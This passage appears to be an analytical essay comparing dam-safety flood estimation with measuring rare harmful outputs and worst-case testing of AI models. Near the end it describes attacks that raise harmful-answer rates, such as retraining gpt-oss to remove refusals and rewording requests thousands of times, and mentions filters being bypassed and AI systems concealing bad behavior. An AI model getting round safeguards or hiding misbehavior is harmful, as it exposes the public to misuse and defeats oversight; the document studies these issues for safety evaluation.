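The usual tool for this is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a range for the true rate based on the number of failures in a sample. Statisticians call it exact because they calculate it from the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. If 4 answers out of 1,000 are harmful, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%. If none are, it runs from zero to about 0.37%.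 This upper limit is slightly higher than the 0.3% from the rule of three, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

When a test produces no failures, the lower end of the interval is always zero, however large the test. We cannot tell from the sample whether the model never gives a harmful answer or gives one once in a billion times. Nazeri and colleagues found a way to prove that the failure rate is above zero without waiting for a failure.

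One method treats all the possible answers to a query as a tree. Each branch is a choice of token to which the model assigns a probability, and the chance of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities along the way. A program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When it reaches a partial answer that is already harmful, it stops following that branch and adds the probability of reaching that point to a running total. If it finds three such partial answers with probabilities of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 in ten million (illustrative numbers), the chance of a harmful answer must be at least 4 in ten million. Any harmful branches it missed can only raise the true figure. Provided the program has correctly identified the harmful answers, this minimum does not carry the 5% chance of error that a 95% confidence interval does.

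In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, the search proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least about 4 in ten million. With the same amount of computing, plain sampling produced no harmful answers and gave a 95% upper limit of 5.2%. The true rate could have been anywhere between those figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For Phi-4, the proven lower bounds on another query were all below one in ten trillion, and in two settings the search found nothing and gave a bound of zero.

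The method gives only a lower bound on the failure rate, so it can never show that a model is safe. It can show that a model is dangerous if the bound is higher than the failure rate the developer is willing to accept. To show that a safeguard is good enough, the developer has to prove that it fails no more often than that rate. A tiny bound doesn't prove this, because harmful answers may be extremely rare or the search may have covered the wrong places, and the developer can't tell which from the number. A catalogue of extreme storms has the same limitation, since it proves that rain can reach a certain depth but not that it can't go higher.

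In principle, the program could also use the same tree to prove an upper bound on the failure rate. It would add up the probabilities of all the complete answers it had found to be harmless and subtract the total from one. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, it would have to find harmless answers that account for more than 99.9999% of the probability. Unless the reply is very short, that probability is spread over too many possible answers to check. Developers who want an upper limit on a small failure rate therefore still have to rely on sampling or forecasts.

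Even the lower bounds apply to one query at a time, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of queries for future work. In three of their four experiments, they also counted an answer as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, so those bounds are proven for the presence of listed words, which is only an indirect measure of harm.

### Choosing realistic queries

Since p varies so much between queries, the choice of test queries can matter more than the choice of statistical method. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the straight line in the Jones experiments may reflect how the queries differed more than how the model behaves. If so, the line could still give good forecasts, but a developer would have to fit a new one for every new kind of query.

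In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' weights. But they generated the queries with a mathematical formula, and the estimated probabilities changed considerably when they used a different one. They warn that their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often such answers would occur in deployment.

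OpenAI has started to test its models on more realistic queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes taking conversations that users had with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. OpenAI can then count how often the new model misbehaves in situations that real users created. According to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this is now part of its safety review, alongside red-teaming and tests for particular dangers.

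Eshra and colleagues note that counting failures in replayed conversations loses precision when the behavior is rare enough, as any count does. A natural next step would be to measure elicitation probabilities on those conversations and extend a line from the highest ones, which would let the developer use realistic queries to forecast failures too rare to count. But past conversations may contain few serious attempts at catastrophic misuse, so the developer would probably need a separate forecast for attackers, based on queries from red-teamers.

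Developers can also keep forecasting after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and refitting the line as real queries arrive. If the highest values rose faster than the line predicted, the developer could strengthen the safeguards before the first harmful answer got through. Data arrives much faster than in hydrology, where each new annual maximum takes a year, because a popular model receives more queries in a minute than most safety tests contain.

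## The case for combining both, and the case for trusting neither

Two large US agencies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, use both methods on the same dam. They estimate the probability of floods of every size, but they also calculate a probable maximum flood (PMF) and may use it as the end point of their estimates. Some AI researchers recommend a similar combination. Others argue that neither method yet provides enough evidence to justify building the most capable AI systems.

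### Combining floods, failures and deaths

*Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019), a Bureau of Reclamation chapter in the two agencies' shared manual, explains the first step. A hydrologist draws a hazard curve, which shows the annual exceedance probability (AEP) of each reservoir level. For a high-hazard dam, the curve must extend to AEPs below 1 in 10,000. Most sites have only 50 to 100 years of records, so hydrologists add data from the surrounding region and, at some dams, traces of ancient floods in the soil.

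Engineers then estimate how likely the dam is to fail at each water level and how many people would die if it did. From these estimates they calculate the yearly probability of failure and the expected number of deaths a year, two measures that the Bureau of Reclamation has used since the late 1990s. The next table shows this calculation for an imaginary dam, with illustrative numbers.

| AEP of the flood | Chance of such a flood in a year | Chance that the dam fails | Deaths if it fails | Yearly chance of failure | Expected deaths a year |
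|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 1% | 200 | 0.000009 | 0.0018 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 | 30% | 100 | 0.000027 | 0.0027 |
| Rarer than 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 90% | 50 | 0.000009 | 0.00045 |
| Total | | | | 0.000045 | 0.005 |

The dam has about a 1-in-22,000 chance of failing each year. The rarest floods are the most likely to destroy it if they occur, but they account for only 9% of the expected deaths, because they are improbable and many people would already have left. The smallest floods in the table account for over a third. The spillway can handle them, but a gate may jam, and the dam could then fail before people have time to leave. An engineer who studied only the probable maximum flood (PMF) would miss that danger.

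### The PMF as an end point

Reclamation still uses the PMF as a first test. If a dam can pass an up-to-date PMF, analysts usually don't study overtopping further, although the manual tells them to consider a blocked or badly operated spillway. If the dam can't pass it, they need a hazard curve.

Sometimes the curve predicts floods larger than the PMF. In 2004 the Bureau of Reclamation attributed such results to uncertainty and to inconsistencies between methods, and treated the PMF as the upper limit. Its current manual also allows analysts to end the curve there.

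The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates privately owned hydropower dams, rejects using the probable maximum flood (PMF) as a limit in probability calculations. Its draft guidance, *Probabilistic Flood Hazard Analysis* (2020), explains that the PMF comes with no probability or uncertainty range. The flood that contributes most to the risk may even be larger than the PMF. FERC still wants engineers to compare the PMF with the flood they choose to design for.

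FERC has the better argument, because the limit matters most at dams whose safety depends on the PMF being right. Suppose that the PMF in the example is the same size as the 1-in-100,000-year flood. Ruling out anything larger might reduce the chance of failure in the rarest floods from 90% to 60%, but the dam's total yearly chance of failure would barely change, from 0.000045 to 0.000042. If a dam can just pass the PMF, however, the full curve puts the yearly chance of overtopping by a larger flood at 1 in 100,000, and the limit reduces that estimate to zero.

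The manual also tells analysts not to assign an AEP to the PMF. One difficulty is that a flood has a volume and a duration as well as a peak, and its effect depends on how full the reservoir is. In an example from the manual, three simulated floods raise a reservoir to within an inch of the same level, even though one brings nearly twice as much water as another. A single design flood therefore has no obvious place on the curve. But the curve still shows how likely the reservoir is to reach the level the PMF would produce.

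The two methods are not independent checks, because they rely on many of the same storms. Sankovich, England and Caldwell (2012), in *Need to Document Extreme Precipitation Events and Revisit PMP*, pointed out that the official estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) for the eastern United States came from a storm collection last updated in the early 1970s. If outdated data omit the worst recent storms, both the PMP and the estimated probabilities may be too low.

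### Australia's probabilities for the PMP

Australian engineers have assigned an annual exceedance probability (AEP) to the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) itself since 1987, when their national flood guideline, *Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, adopted a standard procedure. According to the guideline, nobody could rigorously derive a correct method for such rare floods, but its sponsors wanted the whole country to use the same one.

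An engineer who has an AEP for the PMP can estimate the rainfalls between the end of the rainfall statistics and the PMP. Suppose the statistics end at 300 mm with an AEP of 1 in 1,000, and the PMP is 600 mm with an AEP of 1 in a million (illustrative numbers). In the simplest version, each tenfold drop in the AEP adds 100 mm, so the 10,000-year rainfall is 400 mm and the 100,000-year rainfall is 500 mm. The engineer is interpolating between two points instead of extending a curve past the last one, though the upper point is only an estimate.

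*What is the PMF?* (Nathan, 2021) explains that engineers can assign an annual exceedance probability to the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) without contradiction, because the probability applies to their estimate of the PMP, not to the true physical limit. *Development of the Generalised Southeast Australia Method* (Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, 1996) makes the same distinction and notes that a 1975 cyclone had exceeded one earlier estimate.

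Nathan calculates the AEP by multiplying the chance that an extreme storm occurs in the region by the chance that it lands on the catchment. If a storm of PMP size strikes the region once in 1,000 years on average, and one such storm in 1,000 would land on the catchment, the AEP is about 1 in a million. (These numbers are also illustrative.) A storm is more likely to land on a large catchment, so a large catchment's PMP has a higher AEP. A national standard of "design for the PMP" therefore gives people below some dams much less protection than people below others.

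The Bureau of Meteorology estimated the annual exceedance probability (AEP) of the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) from its southeastern Australia method at about 1 in a million near the coast and 1 in 10 million inland. It warned that the uncertainty was very large and that the figures were mainly useful for comparing estimates. Nathan, Jordan and colleagues have since developed two largely independent methods for estimating this AEP and applied them to two large inland catchments. If the methods agree, engineers have more reason to trust the result, although both still depend on the storm record.

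The PMF has a lower AEP than the PMP because it also assumes pessimistic conditions, such as wet ground. For risk assessments, Nathan recommends a smaller flood, which engineers calculate from the same rain using assumptions chosen to give the flood the same AEP as the rain.

### The 2024 redefinition

In 2024 the National Academies recommended that the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) no longer be defined as a maximum. It would instead be a depth of rain, for a given duration, location and area, "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. Engineers would therefore have to revise each estimate as the climate warmed.

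The committee did not say how low the probability should be. Estimates of the AEP of existing PMPs in the western United States range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, so dams built to the same standard may differ a thousandfold in their yearly chance of a storm that exceeds it. The committee asked federal agencies, states and dam safety officials to develop guidance on AEPs that are "acceptable for infrastructure decisions and society". Until they do, engineers can't use the new definition to determine how much rain to design for.

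The committee wants scientists eventually to simulate the weather many times with computer models, fit a curve to the heaviest simulated rain and read off the depth with the chosen AEP. This would ease the shortage of records, but a simulation of 100,000 years would contain, on average, only one storm with an AEP of 1 in 100,000, so scientists would still have to extrapolate to rarer ones. The models might also produce extreme rain too often or too rarely, so the committee called for a project to test them first. In the meantime, it proposed improving the traditional estimates and using them to help choose the new AEPs. The new standard could therefore keep much of the old one's level of safety without anyone reconsidering that level.

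Congress has made the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, responsible for the update. NOAA's *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization* gives June 2030 as the date for the first new estimates, "if fully funded". After that, the law requires updates at least every ten years.

As of 2026, NOAA is still assembling data. NOAA's *Learning from the past* describes an online library of extreme storms that opened with ten cases and has since grown to 40 storms from 1996 to 2024. The agency's project page still gives the traditional definition of the PMP. For now, US engineers must use the old federal estimates or newer ones that states and dam owners have commissioned.

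### Five industries that mix the two

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five other industries and recommends combining deterministic and probabilistic safety analysis for AI. Deterministic analysis tests whether a system can withstand a fixed list of severe events. The result is pass or fail, and like the PMF it doesn't depend on how likely each event is. Probabilistic analysis estimates the likelihood and harm of as many events as possible.

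| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must survive listed accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, even if a safety system also fails | Yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and of harm outside the plant |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | Ratings of the likelihood and severity of hazards |
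| Finance | Banks must withstand fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession | Chance of losses above a given size |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, which largely ignore how likely an attack is | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull will stay watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

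Nuclear regulators added probabilities to their fixed tests because accidents can involve combinations of failures that are hard to foresee. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, several equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. Analysts now diagram thousands of possible sequences of failures and estimate the probability of each. Plants must still pass the fixed tests as a minimum, whatever those probabilities are.

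The comparison is weaker for cybersecurity. A severity score rates how bad a flaw could be but doesn't guarantee that a system will survive an attack, so the fixed half of the mixture is largely missing. This matters because, of the five industries, cybersecurity is the most like AI misuse. Touzet and colleagues note that companies rarely share data on serious breaches and that attackers adapt to new defenses.

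### Can AI developers offer a fixed guarantee?

Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI risks are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should require proof of this. But they concede that developers can't provide such proof for current models, for three reasons. General-purpose models can do so many things that nobody can list every credible accident. Models can also find ways around safety rules. And evaluators can't directly test some disasters, such as loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

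AI developers can't prove that the probability of failure is zero, but other industries can't either. A reactor that passes its fixed tests is safe against the accidents those tests cover, but a different accident may still happen, as one did at Three Mile Island. Regulators in those industries settle for a conditional guarantee that the system will survive if certain events occur.

For misuse, AI developers can sometimes offer something similar. They need to list only the few kinds of catastrophe that someone might use a model to cause, rather than everything the model might do, and testers can measure how much it helps with each. A model that gives no useful help even without safeguards passes a fixed test, which was the main argument for releasing gpt-oss. This resembles Reclamation's practice of ending the overtopping study when a dam can pass the PMF, and it has the same weakness, because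 the assumed worst case may not be severe enough.

GPT-6.2 Astra would fail such a test in cybersecurity, and for a model like that the concession largely holds. Attackers will look for ways around its safeguards even if the model never does. The developer may be able to guarantee that ordinary software lets only approved accounts reach the model, but it can't guarantee what the model will tell an approved user. Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems and into how current ones work. Until that research succeeds, developers of dangerous models can use the worst case to decide that they need safeguards, but they must rely on probabilities to show that the safeguards are good enough.

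### The argument that no current estimate is good enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has published two essays whose authors doubt that developers can justify their decisions with either kind of evidence. The institute does not necessarily share their views. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the policies stated how much residual risk (the risk left after all precautions) the company would accept, and none included a plan to estimate it.

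The essay's main criticism is that companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against each one, but don't estimate the total risk. They implicitly assume that everything missing from the list is negligible. Anthropic's policy, for example, left out the danger of highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that companies can leave out a dangerous ability if there is good evidence that its risk is below some stated percentage, but not because nobody understands it.

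They also warn companies not to treat test results as an upper limit on a model's abilities. They want developers to publish a number for each kind of risk, including risks nobody has thought of, even if the number begins as a guess. They answer the objection that critics would attack the numbers by saying that inviting such criticism is largely the reason to publish them.

The other essay, MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, is by someone who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. It starts from the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction, and concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work immediately. The author acknowledges that the figure covers the whole field, not one project in one year, and leaves out the benefits of AI.

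The policy review is partly out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the versions it used. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly address the criticism, but the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still set no maximum failure rate for safeguards.

### How much applies to misuse

Both essays are mainly about loss of control. The survey's estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't measure how often someone will use a particular model to make a weapon, so it can't justify stopping a release because of that risk. The former ExxonMobil engineer thinks people can and should try to reduce misuse dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, but mostly doubts that anyone could contain a hostile AI more capable than humans.

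Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they don't, and this distinction does carry over to AI. A driver soon notices a flat tire, but may not notice a flat spare until they need it. The essay applies this to AI systems that learn to conceal bad behavior, but safeguards against misuse can also fail without anyone noticing. An attacker who gets dangerous instructions past a filter has no reason to report it. A period without known failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a dam, where people can see water flowing over the top.

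The demand for a residual risk figure applies as well. To estimate it, a developer would multiply the first three quantities in the next table. Suppose it can narrow them only to these illustrative ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Extra catastrophes a year | 0.000001 | 1 |

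The result could range from one catastrophe in a million years to one a year. Multiplying all the high values exaggerates the upper end, much as assuming the worst about every factor at once can exaggerate a dam's probable maximum flood. The range is still too wide to justify a release, and the critics are right that leaving it unpublished doesn't make it narrower.

But the developer can also use the calculation to see what to improve. If the developer could show that attackers get past the safeguards no more than once in 1,000 attempts, the upper figure would fall from one catastrophe a year to one a century. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 independent, realistic attacks with no successes. Such a test would be difficult, but far easier than one for a failure rate of one in a million.

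### Replies open to developers

Developers can object that a probability estimate nobody can check may be worse than none. The objection has a precedent in the US Navy's submarine safety program, which does not accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, on the grounds that nobody can verify them. But the Navy requires physical evidence in their place, such as tests of the hull materials. A developer that refuses to give probabilities has to offer equally strong evidence of another kind, and for the most capable models it usually can't.

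Today's mature industries began operating before they could estimate their risks. US nuclear plants had been producing electricity since the 1950s, but the first systematic study of their accident probabilities did not appear until 1975. Governments also don't empty every reservoir whose dam can't pass the probable maximum flood. But an engineered epidemic could harm people worldwide, while a dam failure harms those in one valley, so AI developers have less room to learn from early mistakes.

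Another reply is that stopping may not remove the danger. A dam that is never built can't drown anyone, but if a company withholds an AI model, a less careful competitor may go ahead. That is why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. The argument is serious for a company that is only slightly ahead, but every company in the race can use it, and it doesn't justify keeping the estimate secret.

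Crewed spaceflight shows that people sometimes accept high risks for a benefit they value. NASA's limit for a single mission is a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, and the actual rate of fatal failures has been closer to 1 in 100. Astronauts volunteer knowing this, but most of the possible victims of AI misuse have not been asked, so developers can't rely on their consent.

Developers also have a financial interest in a low estimate. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the risk, independent experts check the work, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. Under FERC's similar process for dams, owners make most of the decisions but need the agency's agreement. An outside check would make an overly optimistic estimate harder to defend, though the experts would need access to the developer's models and test results.

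## Is there a maximum, and do worst-case estimates reach it?

An engineer who relies on the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) assumes that rainfall has an upper limit and that meteorologists' estimates reach it. Both assumptions must hold, because if the estimate is below the limit, a larger storm is still possible. AI developers who test a model without safeguards make a similar assumption when they treat the worst result they found as roughly the worst the model can do.

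### The search for a physical limit

The hydrologist Robert Horton tried for decades to derive a limit on rainfall from physics. He considered how fast air can rise in a storm, how wide the rising column can be and how much vapor it holds. Later he added sinking air, the sorting of raindrops by size and the rotation of storms. He never completed a theory, and much of this work was still unpublished when he died in 1945. According to the National Academies, researchers have done little on the question since.

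Meteorologists can write the rain at one place as a product of four quantities:

rain = E × w × q × D

Here q is the moisture in the air entering the storm, w is the average speed at which that air rises, E is the share of the condensed moisture that falls as rain, and D is how long the rain lasts. The designer chooses D, temperature limits how much vapor air can hold, and E is close to one in the heaviest storms. But meteorologists cannot calculate a limit for the product because they cannot say how large w could be, and they struggle even to measure the most violent updrafts.

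The National Academies conclude that no theory based on first principles shows that rainfall has a limit or how high one would be, but they have not proved that rainfall is unlimited. The atmosphere holds a finite amount of water, but that ceiling is far too high to design for, so engineers need to know whether there is a much lower one.

Any such limit would also change with the climate. Air can hold about 7% more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, so a maximum that is correct today would probably be too low in a warmer climate.

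### Evidence from rainfall records

Some hydrologists have looked for the limit in world records. They plot the greatest rainfall ever measured for each duration and draw a curve over the points. The 1994 committee published one such curve, in which R is the rain in inches and D the duration in hours:

R = 16.4 × D^0.48

The curve gives about 3,240 mm of rain for three days and 4,530 mm for six. In February 2007, rain on La Réunion, a mountainous island in the Indian Ocean, exceeded the curve by 500 to more than 1,000 mm over periods of three to six days.

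Statisticians have also fitted generalized extreme value (GEV) curves to the records of individual stations. The estimated shape parameter is often zero or above, which means the fitted curve has no upper limit. More than 5,000 US flood records show a similar pattern. The National Academies conclude that the statistical evidence favors distributions with heavy tails and no upper limit. But the shape is hard to estimate from short records, and a curve with a very high limit can look the same as one with no limit over a century of data.

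Even when a fitted curve has a limit, that limit may be a poor basis for design. The next table uses an illustrative station with a location parameter of 100 mm and a scale parameter of 30 mm.

| Shape | Rainfall with an AEP of 1 in a million | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 198 mm | 200 mm |
| −0.1 | 325 mm | 400 mm |
| −0.02 | 462 mm | 1,600 mm |

With a shape of −0.3, the limit is barely above the million-year rainfall, so designing for the million-year rainfall gives almost the same protection as designing for the limit. As the shape goes from −0.1 to −0.02, the million-year rainfall rises by 42% but the limit quadruples. A design based on the limit then depends on small differences in the shape, which is the parameter statisticians find hardest to estimate. The National Academies therefore prefer a rainfall depth with a very low annual exceedance probability (AEP), even if a true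 maximum exists.

### How often rain might exceed the PMP

If rainfall has no upper limit near the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), there must be some chance that a storm will exceed the PMP. Koutsoyiannis estimated a return period of about 60,000 years for Hershfield's statistical version, which lies 15 standard deviations above a station's average. Koutsoyiannis also notes that the World Meteorological Organization's manual mentions values of 25 to 30 standard deviations in the United States and Canada. At a station with an average of 80 mm and a standard deviation of 30 mm (illustrative numbers), using these values would raise the estimated maximum from 530 mm to between 830 and 980 mm.

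Most PMP estimates come from moisture scaling instead. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *A probabilistic approach to the concept of Probable Maximum Precipitation*, applied that method to one weather station in Athens and four in the Netherlands. For Athens they took the ten heaviest daily rainfalls in each calendar month, 120 in all, and scaled each to the highest moisture for its month. The largest result, 240 mm, became the PMP. The next largest was about 190 mm, so without that one day in the record, the PMP would have been about a fifth lower.

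They then replaced the usual 100-year moisture value with rarer ones, and the PMP kept rising. A GEV curve fitted to yearly maximum rainfall at Athens put the chance of exceeding the PMP at 0.27% in any year, or about once in 370 years. They considered that risk unacceptable for a major dam.

This was a harsh test, because they scaled only storms recorded at the station. Meteorologists include storms recorded elsewhere to avoid relying on one short record, and estimates made that way seem much harder to exceed. According to *Estimation of the probable maximum precipitation in Barcelona (Spain)*, the 1994 committee put the return period of American PMPs at between 100,000 and a billion years. The National Academies cite a higher chance of exceeding the PMP for the catchment of Whittier Narrows Dam in California, with an average estimate of about 1 in 21,000 a year and an uncertainty range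 that spans a factor of nearly 1,000.

### Where the calculation can be too optimistic

Moisture scaling works only if at least one storm in the catalogue had winds close to the most effective possible. But the US Geological Survey has measured many extreme floods for which there is little or no rainfall data, which implies that the catalogue lacks many storms of PMP size. Funding for storm studies also dwindled after the last major federal dam was completed in the early 1980s. Missing storms can only make the estimate too low, because adding a storm can never reduce the catalogue's highest value.

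Actual moisture can also exceed the assumed "maximum". Depending on the data available, analysts may use the dew point with a 100-year return period, which by definition is exceeded about once a century. Or they may use a sea surface temperature two standard deviations above average, which is exceeded about 2% of the time if sea temperatures follow a bell curve.

Analysts then cap the scaling factor at 1.5. Suppose a storm dropped 400 mm of rain from air that held 40 mm of moisture, in a place where the maximum moisture is 78 mm (illustrative numbers). Full scaling would give 780 mm of rain, but the cap reduces this to 600 mm. A cap is reasonable because scaling up a weak storm too far may produce one that could never happen, but the National Academies found no clear justification for choosing 1.5.

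More fundamentally, the method increases the moisture but leaves the winds unchanged, as if the two were independent. Condensing vapor releases heat, which can make the air rise faster and draw in more moist air. Observers found that the 1947 storm at Holt, Missouri, strengthened as the incoming air became moister. Recent research suggests that, in percentage terms, the heaviest one-hour rainfalls increase 1.5 to 2 times as much as the moisture does. A 30% rise in moisture would then turn a 100 mm downpour into 145 to 160 mm, while the standard method gives 130 mm. The assumption seems to hold better for rain that lasts a day or more, so the error matters most for small catchments, where short storms cause the worst floods.

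Some estimates also depend heavily on where meteorologists assume a single storm could have occurred. In the federal estimates, they may move the 1942 Smethport storm within an area that stretches about 1,000 miles, from northern Alabama to central New York. The area ends near the western crest of the Appalachians, on the reasoning that such a storm could not cross the mountains. The National Academies call this plausible but say that nobody has presented compelling scientific arguments for it. For rain lasting less than a day, moving the boundary changes the PMP across large parts of the eastern United States.

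The choice of storm type can have a similar effect. The remnants of Hurricane Ida, which struck the northeastern states in 2021, could plausibly count as a tropical storm, an extratropical storm or a local one. Each classification would lead to different PMP estimates for the places meteorologists might move the storm to. Several recent state studies have also dropped the smooth envelope over the results, which generally lowers the estimates and leaves abrupt jumps on the map.

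### Storms that reached or exceeded the estimates

John Riedel and Louis Schreiner's *Comparison of Generalized Estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation With Greatest Observed Rainfalls* (National Weather Service, 1980) lists more than 240 American storms that produced at least half the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). Averaged over ten square miles, the smallest area on the PMP maps, the Smethport storm reached 97% of the six-hour PMP, and a 1935 storm at Cherry Creek, Colorado, reached 89%. Both had seemed to exceed the PMP because of their rainfall at single points, which was more than 30.8 inches in four and a half hours at Smethport and 24 inches in less than six hours at Cherry Creek.

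The Smethport figure is not an independent test, because the meteorologists who drew the 1978 PMP maps for the eastern states used the Smethport storm. An estimate should not fall below a storm that went into it. Even so, the "maximum" for Smethport was only about 3% more than the rain that had already fallen there.

Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017, was a fairer test because it came 39 years after the maps. *Hurricane Harvey Highlights Need to Assess the Adequacy* (2019) compares the rain over 72 hours with the PMP:

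| Area | Harvey's rainfall | PMP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 square miles | 805 mm | 780 mm |
| 10,000 square miles | 686 mm | 673 mm |

The Harris County Flood Control District's *Interim Hurricane Harvey Report* gives the highest four-day rainfall total at a single gauge as 47.4 inches, or 95% of the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). Kappel and Hultstrand (2020) call Harvey "truly" a PMP event.

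Harvey's rainfall exceeded the PMP by only 2% to 3%, which measurement errors could explain. But Harvey was not the worst storm possible. The National Academies cite an estimate that its highest totals would have been much larger if it had moved as slowly as earlier forecasts suggested. This weakens a possible defense of the method, that it predicted almost exactly how much rain an extraordinary hurricane would bring.

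We can use one such storm to roughly judge the PMP's annual exceedance probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the eastern United States consists of 400 separate areas of 5,000 square miles, and that storms strike them independently. The chance of at least one storm with rain above the PMP in 39 years would be 14% if each area had a 1-in-100,000 chance of one each year, and 79% if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance. Harvey therefore fits the 1-in-10,000 chance better, although a single storm is weak evidence.

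*A Detailed Rainfall Analysis and Probabilistic Perspective of Hurricane Harvey's Extraordinary Rainfall* points out that most major infrastructure in Houston survived the storm. This is only limited support for the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) estimates, because Harvey exceeded the PMP over large areas and long durations, so a dam with a small catchment may never have been exposed to its design storm.

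A worst-case method can also fail when engineers use it outside the conditions for which they developed it. *Hydrologic Research Needs for Dam Safety* (Harris and Feldman, 2001), a collection of workshop papers, includes one such case. Jerry Webb of the US Army Corps of Engineers described using the American method to assess spillways in Nicaragua. Hurricane Mitch had brought rain to such a large area that the outer parts of the calculated storm fell far short of the actual rainfall, and the engineers had to adjust their figures.

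### Evidence that some estimates are too high

Another paper from the workshop describes a dispute over Cherry Creek Dam, which protects Denver. Engineers designed its spillway in 1944 for 11.5 inches of rain. Later studies raised the figure to 23.9 inches in 1970 and 29.2 inches in 1993, and a study of the site then reduced it to 24.7 inches. If the last figure is right, the original design allowed for less than half the rain that the worst storm could bring.

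Critics argued that the new figures were far too high. Traces of ancient floods indicated that no flood in the basin had exceeded 100,000 cubic feet a second in the past 10,000 years. The probable maximum flood (PMF) based on 24.7 inches of rain peaked at 524,000 cubic feet a second. According to Harris and Feldman, evidence from elsewhere in the western United States also suggests that the largest floods of the past 10,000 years were well below the PMF.

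This is strong evidence that some PMFs are very rare, but it doesn't show that they can't be exceeded. By the rule of three, 10,000 years without a flood of a given size show only that its yearly chance is below about 1 in 3,300. The PMF is supposed to be much rarer than that. According to the workshop summary, hydrologists may also have underestimated the ancient floods, because they have to calculate each flow from the height of the traces it left.

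Defenders can also point to steps in the method that raise the estimate. The National Academies explain that meteorologists draw an envelope over the highest results partly because the worst conditions have probably not yet occurred for every area and duration. Scaling can also raise the estimate too much. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, a Japanese study, tests this against rainfall from a large set of climate simulations.

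*Analyzing Uncertainty in Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* compares PMPs with the 3,000-year rainfall estimated from the simulations. PMPs based on moisture measured high in the atmosphere were close to this benchmark in most areas. The usual method, which estimates moisture from dew points at ground level, produced PMPs well above the benchmark in places with low dew points. Limiting the scaling factor to 2.0 brought these PMPs closer to it.

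The comparison supports having some cap, although the cap that worked in Japan is well above the American 1.5. It is weaker evidence that PMPs are too high for dam safety. A dam that can withstand only the 3,000-year rainfall has about a 3% chance of getting a larger one within a century, so a true maximum should be well above that rainfall.

Overestimates may cancel out underestimates at some dams, but nobody has shown that they do so in general. Errors at different dams can't offset each other, because an oversized spillway in Colorado doesn't protect people living below an undersized one in Texas.

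### Why an AI test gives only a lower limit

The strongest attack that testers find is like the largest storm in a catalogue. It shows that the model can do at least that much damage, but not how much more it could do. Developers who treat that damage as the maximum assume that no attacker will find a stronger attack.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show how large the difference can be. Retraining raised gpt-oss's score on questions about biological threats from zero to above the level of human experts. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered was 46 times as high with 10,000 tries as with one, and choosing the riskiest rewording made the share for Phi-4 about six times as high.

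These gaps mostly show that a model will do something it had seemed to refuse, and a careful tester removes refusals before measuring ability. It is harder to know whether the retrained model is performing as well as it can. OpenAI's cybersecurity training barely improved gpt-oss, which could mean that the model was near its limit or that the training was poor. A better setup might also have improved the models' results in the Zero Energy tests. This hardly matters for the models that succeeded every time, but it means that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not establish a ceiling.

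The weaknesses of worst-case AI testing closely resemble those of the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). Testers can try only the attacks they know or can invent, so their set of attacks is incomplete. They also have to assume a limit on the attacker's resources, and a real attacker may use more.

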